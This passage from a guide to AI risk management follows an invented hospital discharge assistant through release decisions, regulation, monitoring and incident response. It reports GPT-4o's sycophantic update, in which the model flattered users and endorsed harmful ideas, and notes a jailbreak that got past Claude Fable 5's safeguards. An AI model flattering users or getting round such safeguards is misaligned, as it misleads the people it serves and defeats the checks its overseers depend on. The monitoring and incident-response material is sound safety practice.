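The decision-maker also has to understand what she is signing. Barrett and colleagues argue that this used to be easier to assume, because people had to understand a system to write a good safety case for it. Now teams are in a hurry, and an AI model can write a coherent case that nobody has thought through. They propose that the decision-maker write a statement claiming to understand the decision, how the organisation has framed it, the system and its setting, and the safety argument. She would support the claim by showing that she can explain, reason, predict,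 challenge and revise, and she would list what she doesn't understand and whether it matters.

A simple version of this test takes half an hour. An assessor could ask the medical director what would happen if pharmacists caught 80% of errors instead of 90%. She should be able to say that the 7 errors in the first row of the register would become 14, and that the hospital would exceed its limit. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for two scenarios but haven't tried them on real decision-makers, so nobody knows how well the tests work.

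The signed record should state the version of the assistant, the wards, the evidence, any remaining objections, the date permission ends and the conditions for stopping. If the medical director overrules a reviewer, the record should include the overruled view in the reviewer's own words.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, but not to the public. The system card, a document that describes a model and its tests, explains the decision in unusual detail.

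Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour alignment review before using an early version widely inside the company. Further tests showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could use this ability as easily as defenders, and Anthropic decided to give defenders access first.

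In a formal risk assessment under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, company experts document their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. For Mythos Preview, the company concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The assessment covered misaligned models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk, but not cyberattacks, the danger that led to the restriction. In a footnote, Anthropic states that the decision to withhold the model from the public did not stem from the policy's requirements.

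The evidence behind the assessment was also weaker than the conclusion suggests. The model scored close to the maximum on many of the objectively scored tests, so Anthropic relied more on trends and on its staff's impressions, which it called subjective and not necessarily reliable. It also acknowledged discovering oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these limitations, but they mean its conclusion that "risks remain low" was an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

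Anthropic had said that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the model that also underlies the new Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This works much like the discharge assistant's handovers and has the same drawback, because some legitimate scientific and security work also goes to the weaker model. Before the release, Anthropic ran safety evaluations and internal red-teaming, and outsiders tried to defeat the safeguards.

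On 12 June, three days after the public release, the US government issued a directive barring people who aren't US citizens from using either model. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from everyone else, so it suspended access for all users, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. It lifted the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed the jailbreak, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

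Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, the safety of the public version depended on the safeguards. Testing by Anthropic and outsiders had not prevented the jailbreak. The jailbreak doesn't prove the release was a mistake, since a determined public will find things that a limited number of testers won't. But an organisation that relies on safeguards should have a plan for when somebody gets past them, and should know whether it can withdraw the system from some users without withdrawing it from everyone. The hospital can prepare by making sure it can switch the assistant off on one ward.

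In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some of its work on its Astra model because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, and that this might be the first public example of a leading developer doing so for that reason. OpenAI said it would eventually release Astra, and has since done so.

### What the law requires before release

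The AI RMF is voluntary, but some organisations have legal duties. Most of these duties regulate how an organisation decides whether to release a system and let the organisation set the acceptable level of risk.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to MEASURE 2.6. A provider of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand, which would make it harder to choose a tolerance after seeing the results. The discharge assistant would probably count as high-risk if it were a medical device that needed outside assessment. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A hospital in the EU should check which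 date applies to its system.

Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Developers who follow it are expected to decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable and to go ahead only if the model is within that level. Touzet and colleagues note that the code also calls for risk modelling, so capability scores alone aren't enough.

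California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they deploy a new model, they must also publish a report on it that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. The act sets no limit on acceptable risk, but it makes a company's once-voluntary framework enforceable by the state, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

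New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor agreed to sign it only with changes that brought it closer to California's law. Neither state's law would apply to the hospital, which doesn't develop models of this kind.

US bank examiners received a framework in November 2026 for reviewing how banks use AI. It covers 16 topics, including permitted use, human control, testing and independent challenge, and suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more damage. It is guidance and sets no pass mark. Its most useful idea is that risk depends on what a system is allowed to do, not on how advanced it is. A simple program that can make payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.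 By the same reasoning, the discharge assistant would need a new release decision if the hospital let it change prescriptions.

The US government can also intervene directly, as it did with Fable 5, but developers have little idea what to expect. In August, officials briefed companies on a framework for reviewing advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework didn't specify how long a review would take or what level of national risk would trigger one. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) criticises the administration for using increasingly drastic powers over AI companies without a coherent strategy. The threat of a recall may make developers more careful, but they can't design tests to meet an undefined standard.

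### Do voluntary frameworks change decisions?

There is little evidence on whether frameworks change release decisions, because outsiders rarely see when one does. If a company quietly delays a model for a month to fix a problem, the public may never learn of it.

OpenAI's delay of Astra is probably the best evidence that frameworks matter, because the company slowed down as the model approached a written threshold. But it was rewriting the framework at the same time, and it might have slowed down without one. Anthropic also made wider access to Mythos-level models depend on safeguards, as it had said it would, though it judged for itself when they were good enough.

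The restriction on Mythos Preview is more awkward for supporters of these frameworks. It is one of the clearest cases of a company withholding a model for safety reasons, yet Anthropic says its policy didn't require the restriction. The policy may still have helped, since a company that tests its models thoroughly is more likely to notice an unexpected danger. On that view, frameworks are useful mainly for the testing they lead to, and their thresholds matter less.

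Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, in apparent violation of commitments the company had made to governments. Google also didn't answer direct questions about whether it had given the model to US or British government evaluators. It published a model card later. DeepMind's safety case covered this model, but outside reviewers who had read the case, the card and the company's framework still couldn't tell whether the case had influenced the release.

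*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it is growing dangerously fast. These fears don't prove that the companies will release the models, and worried staff may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But a framework fails at one of its main purposes if the company's own employees don't trust it to stop a dangerous release.

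Voluntary frameworks have produced a lot of testing and much more published information than there would otherwise be, but there is little evidence that their thresholds have stopped a release a company wanted. An assessor can check this at any organisation, including the hospital, by asking for an example of a system that its process delayed, restricted or rejected, and for the record of who decided. An organisation that has approved 40 systems in a row may have chosen them well, but its process has not yet been tested on a system that somebody important wanted but the evidence didn't support.

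## Monitoring, incident response and re-evaluation

Suppose the trial succeeds and the hospital extends the discharge assistant to every ward, where it writes about 274 drafts a day (the hospital's figures are still invented). The medical director approved one version of the assistant, for certain patients, with pharmacists reviewing drafts at a certain pace. Any of these can change after release, so the hospital has to keep checking that its evidence still applies, and to find and stop new faults quickly.

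### Why evidence expires

*MIL-HDBK-338B*, a US Department of Defense reliability handbook, points out that software does not wear out, so a program that worked in the past will work in the future if its hardware, code and connections to other systems stay the same. This is less reassuring for the discharge assistant, because a language model can respond differently to the same input and much around it changes.

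Before release, the hospital can turn its list of changes that count into triggers for re-evaluation.

| What changes | Trigger (invented) | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version number in the log changes | Goes back to the old version until the new one passes the release test |
| Prompt | Anyone edits it | Repeats the tests for every serious failure mode |
| Data | A prescribing guideline changes, or the mix of patients leaves its usual range | Checks the reference material and tests 300 affected cases |
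| Tools | The laboratory or record system gets new software | Repeats the tool-failure tests |
| Users | Pharmacists review more than 20 drafts an hour, or a new kind of ward joins | Measures the catch rate again |
| Nothing obvious | Six months have passed | Tests a fresh random sample |

Each trigger should be an event that nobody can dispute. The last row is included because suppliers don't announce everything. Under MANAGE 3.1, NIST lists an irregular release schedule, sparse documentation and incomplete change management as warning signs in a supplier. The hospital's contract should also require the supplier to keep the old version available, because otherwise the hospital may have no version to go back to.

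Repeating the full test of 10,500 drafts after every update would take too much of the pharmacists' time. The hospital can instead run both versions on the same 10,500 patients and have pharmacists grade only the cases in which the instructions differ. If 5% differ, they have 525 pairs to compare. This comparison shows whether the new version is worse than the old one. It can't reveal errors that both versions make, so for those the hospital still depends on its evidence about the old version.

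### NIST's study of monitoring

MEASURE 2.6 asks for real-time monitoring, but there is no agreed way to do it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026; NIST AI 800-4) collects the views of people who have tried. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and a review of 87 papers released by June 2025. It sorts monitoring into six categories.

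| Category | Question | Measure for the assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Serious errors per 1,000 drafts |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Minutes of downtime |
| Human factors | How do people and the system work together? | Share of planted errors that pharmacists catch |
| Security | Is it open to attack or misuse? | Hidden instructions found in referral letters |
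| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Records opened without permission |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects on people? | Readmissions caused by medicines |

The most basic gap was a lack of trusted standards for methods and tools. One attendee said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Attendees also lacked performance baselines and good sets of correct answers to compare outputs with, and they found it hard to detect gradual decline. Organisations share little information about incidents, partly because they have few incentives to share it. Monitoring costs money and needs skilled staff, and the logs can expose private information.

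Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. That is plausible, though the difference also depends on who attended the workshop and which papers the team found. The hospital may therefore find little published advice on its most important safeguard, the pharmacist.

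The report lists problems without ranking them or testing any solutions. It leaves open how often to monitor and what should trigger a re-evaluation. One attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A team therefore can't defend its monitoring plan by saying it followed the standard method. It has to explain why its measures would reveal the failures it is worried about.

### What to watch

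Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring a system's inputs and outputs, and the actions an agent takes in between. Each signal is ambiguous, so the hospital has to look at several together.

**Inputs** can change before any error appears. If the hospital opens a heart unit, more patients will take blood thinners, and the assistant will handle more of its most dangerous cases.

**Outputs** include the doses. Ordinary software can count how many drafts fail the check against the hospital's drug dictionary. A jump from two failures a day to twenty is a fast warning, even if the check blocks all twenty drafts.

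Overrides and abstentions are harder to interpret. A rise in abstentions, where the assistant declines a case and hands it over, could mean more unusual patients or a broken laboratory connection. A fall deserves just as much attention, because the assistant may have started answering cases it used to decline.

Monitoring should check an agent's actions before they take effect. Besides rules that check each tool call separately, Pan and colleagues recommend a second monitor for sequences in which every step is ordinary but the sequence as a whole doesn't fit the task, such as when an assistant opens forty patients' records to write one draft. The response can escalate with the danger, from extra logging to pausing the agent, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the system.

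The hospital also needs to hear from patients, but a pop-up survey won't be enough. Workshop attendees told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore these surveys or answer only when they are unhappy. Printing a pharmacist's telephone number on the sheet would probably bring in fewer but more useful reports.

### Drift and control limits

Drift means that live conditions have moved away from the conditions the team tested. NIST suggests comparing new inputs and outputs with the test data and setting up alerts for unusual differences. A simple way to do this is to set control limits, which mark the range expected from chance alone.

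Suppose 10% of patients take blood thinners. The hospital writes about 1,918 drafts a week, so the standard error of the weekly share is:

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,918) = 0.7 percentage points

Limits set three standard errors above and below the average are about 7.9% and 12.1%. If the share reaches 14%, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The alarm means that the test sample no longer matches the hospital's patients, even if the assistant has made no mistakes.

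Input monitoring misses concept drift, such as the effect of a new prescribing guideline, because the patients look the same as before. Only comparing the system's outputs with correct answers can reveal it. NIST recommends doing this as new answers become available, but according to papers reviewed by Rao and colleagues, those answers are often late, expensive or missing. This is less of a problem for the hospital, whose pharmacists correct drafts every day.

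### How long a fault runs

Suppose a supplier's update makes the assistant write some doses in milligrams instead of micrograms, and the rate of serious errors rises from 1 to 10 per 1,000 drafts.

| | Stopped after five days | Stopped after six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts written | 1,370 | 68 |
| Drafts with a serious error | 14 | 0.7 |
| Serious errors that reach patients | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| Pharmacist-hours to recheck every draft | About 70 | About 3 |

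The five-day fault uses up about a seventh of the hospital's yearly limit of 10 errors. It also creates far more work, because the hospital has to recheck every draft from those five days and call patients who have already gone home.

These figures hold only if pharmacists still catch 90% of errors, but a new fault may produce errors they aren't used to looking for. If they missed 40%, between five and six errors would reach patients over the five days. The table also spreads drafts evenly over 24 hours. Most patients leave during the day, so six daytime hours could easily include 160 drafts.

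### False alarms and delay

The obvious alarm counts the serious errors that pharmacists catch. They normally catch about one every four days, but with the fault they catch about 2.5 a day. The hospital has to decide how many in one day should set off the alarm, and it can use the Poisson distribution to calculate the consequences of each choice.

| Errors caught in one day that trigger the alarm | False alarms | Average time to an alarm after the fault starts |
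|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | About 9 a year | 1.4 days |
| 3 or more | About 3 every four years | 2.2 days |
| 4 or more | About 1 every 22 years | 4.3 days |

The middle row looks like a reasonable compromise for a fault this large, but it works badly for a small one. If the error rate only doubled, from 1 to 2 per 1,000, the same alarm would take 72 days on average to go off. A monthly total works better for slow changes. An alarm at 13 or more caught errors in 30 days would give about one false alarm every two years and detect the doubling in about six weeks. The hospital can run both alarms, using the first to catch large faults quickly and the more sensitive monthly one to catch smaller changes. False alarms will be more frequent than calculated here because errors tend to cluster.

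Neither alarm would reliably stop the fault within six hours, because pharmacists would catch an average of 0.6 errors in that time, with a 54% chance of catching none. A hospital that promises a six-hour response therefore needs a signal that appears sooner than serious errors do.

The hospital could use sentinel cases, which are fixed cases with known answers. For example, it could choose 300 past patients whose doses the assistant has always got right, and have software check the assistant's doses for them every night and after every update. If the fault affects 1 in 100 such cases, there is a 95% chance that at least one will fail. The set should include drugs measured in micrograms, because 300 patients on antibiotics would not reveal this fault.

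Adding more alarms produces more false alarms. For most measures, Boston and colleagues flagged values at least two standard deviations worse than average, which occur by chance about 2.3% of the time if the measure follows a bell curve. A hospital that checked 20 such measures daily would get about 168 false alarms a year, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

Boston and colleagues handled the volume by sorting findings by severity. Their rules sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 less severe ones to automatic tracking, which cut review 43-fold. That reduction doesn't establish that people saw the right findings, since the monitors had failed to pick out the planted errors. The hospital should have a pharmacist check a random sample of the findings its own rules set aside.

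### Detecting, containing and recovering

Response time has three parts, and a single figure can hide a slow one.

- Time to detect runs from the start of the fault until someone who can act knows about it.
- Time to contain runs from then until the fault can't harm any more patients.
- Time to recover runs from containment until the hospital has a tested repair and normal service.

For practical purposes, a fault is not detected until someone reads the alarm. Containment includes drafts waiting to print and sheets that patients have taken home. The team usually doesn't know at first when the fault began, so it has to go back through the logs to find the first bad draft. If it measures response time from the first alarm instead, the response can look quick even when the fault ran unnoticed for a month.

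The hospital's earlier drill measured only how quickly the system stopped; the last draft appeared 90 seconds after a pharmacist pressed stop. A fuller drill would also measure how staff respond. For example, someone could plant a unit error in the sentinel cases on a Saturday without warning the staff on duty.

| Time (invented) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The simulated fault starts |
| 13:30 | The sentinel alarm sounds |
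| 14:15 | A pharmacist reads it |
| 14:58 | The deputy medical director answers the telephone and agrees to stop the assistant |
| 15:00 | The last draft appears |
| 17:30 | Staff finish rechecking the day's drafts |

Drafting stopped after six hours, but containment took until 17:30 because an unchecked sheet from the morning could still have hurt someone. The drill also suggests two easy improvements. The alarm could go to a pager, and the pharmacist on duty could be allowed to press stop without asking anyone. Giving the pharmacist that authority would sometimes lead to an unnecessary stop, which would mean a few hours of extra writing.

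Turning the assistant off can also create a risk that the hospital's logs won't show. Workshop attendees told Rao and colleagues that staff sometimes use AI services on personal accounts even when they have an approved tool. If the ward is busy and the assistant is off, someone may paste a list of a patient's medicines into a public chatbot. The drill should include the backup process, with enough pharmacists to keep it manageable for staff.

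### Learning from each failure

A failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) is a loop that takes each failure from report to tested repair. The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-2155* (1995) includes a Failure Review Board and steps for reporting, analysing, verifying and correcting a failure and closing the report. The Aerospace Corporation, which advises US space programmes, says such a board aims to find the root cause and make a lasting correction.

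The hospital should report the errors that pharmacists catch as well as those that reach patients. In the five-day fault, pharmacists would catch about 12 errors and miss 1.4 on average. There is a 25% chance that no error would reach a patient, and a hospital that investigated only harm might then have no incident to investigate.

Verifying a reported failure is harder for an AI system than for a pump, because the failure may not happen again on the next run. If an assistant gets a case wrong 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that five repeat runs will all miss the error. The team would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again, so it shouldn't close a report as "could not reproduce" after a few attempts.

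The **analysis** should look for root causes beyond "the model made a mistake". The supplier's update changed how the assistant wrote units, but the hospital should also ask why it accepted the update without a test and why the dose check let the wrong unit through. Pan and colleagues note that identifying the type and location of a fault from an agent's logs is still difficult. The log therefore needs to link each draft to the model version, prompt, records and tool results behind it. NIST also asks organisations to preserve this material for later review.

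**Correction** should change the hospital's documents as well as its software. In the FMEA, the unit error had an occurrence rating of 2, or about 1 in 150,000 drafts. The fault caused the error in about 1 in 100 drafts, so the rating was far too low for the days after an update. The team raises the rating and adds a row for "the supplier changes the model without notice". It also adds the failed cases to the sentinel set, along with variations of them that use other drugs.

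The hospital may also change the tolerance after the incident, but it shouldn't loosen it. The limit stays at 10 serious errors a year, and the errors from the fault count towards it. The hospital could add a time limit, such as no more than six hours between a faulty update and the last unsafe draft. If the investigation finds that a type of error is more harmful than the pharmacists had thought, they should move it to a higher severity class.

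**Close-out** requires evidence that the repair worked. Waymo's repeated recalls over freeway construction zones show why a report should not be closed as soon as the software ships. About 300 error-free cases involving the affected drugs would show that the error rate is below 1 in 100, which is enough to rule out the original fault but far from enough to restore the old rating. Pan and colleagues suggest treating each repair as a dated event and comparing failure rates before and after it, accounting for the number of drafts.

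NIST advises organizations to "decommission" systems that exceed the risk tolerance, but a strict reading would include systems that exceed it by chance. An assistant that causes an average of 7 serious errors a year has about a 10% chance of causing 11 or more in a given year. The eleventh error should lead to a pause and an investigation. The hospital should withdraw the assistant permanently if it can't find a repair that brings the expected number of errors back under the limit.

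### Cruise's October 2023 crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the car braked but hit her, stopped, and then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet. In a later recall, Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull the car out of traffic, which would normally put it in a safe state.

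Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA within a day and update the report after ten days. Its reports of 3 and 11 October both left out the dragging, although Cruise had given NHTSA the full video before filing the first. A report on 3 November, 32 days after the crash, was the first to describe the dragging. NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about it when it filed the two October reports.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles took away Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver, and the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, Newsday reported. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It had already paid another state regulator a $112,500 fine, and the injured woman received a settlement between $8 million and $12 million, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024).

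The consent order's other terms are a more useful model than the fine. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report its mileage, software updates and known traffic violations. It also had to report the safety benchmarks it would need to meet to maintain or expand its service, and those that would require it to cut back. A review of its older reports led Cruise to add missing details to four more of them.

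In this case the cameras recorded everything, and the failure was in turning that record into a report. The hospital can guard against this by having someone outside the project compare each incident report with the logs before it is sent, and by requiring the report to cover what happened after the assistant first stopped.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when their ideas were harmful.

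OpenAI reported that its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. By Sunday, users' complaints and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

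Detection therefore took about two days, partial containment took a few more hours, and recovery lasted until Tuesday. OpenAI could respond this quickly because the old version was still available, but two days is a long time at that scale, and nobody knows how many people acted on bad advice. The trial couldn't have been expected to catch the problem, since it measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' impressions, the kind of changes a FRACAS should produce.

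### Duties to report incidents

The AI RMF only encourages organisations to share information about incidents. Several laws require it, mostly from the companies that develop AI systems.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline after learning of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU medical device rules | Manufacturer | 15 days, 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health, 2 for a serious public health threat |
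| EU code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers that follow the code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours |

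The first row depends on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has moved to postpone. The medical device rules already apply. If the discharge assistant were a medical device in the EU, its manufacturer would report a serious overdose under those rules, and the AI Act would add little beyond a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. The hospital's main job would be to tell the manufacturer at once. Neither state law applies to the hospital.

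These rules will fill only a little of the information gap that Rao and colleagues describe. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but these may lack the detail another developer needs to recognise the same fault in its own system.

The deadlines also start when an organisation learns of an incident or establishes that one has occurred. A hospital that took five days to notice the unit error could still meet a 15-day deadline, even though most of the harm would have happened before the 15 days began.
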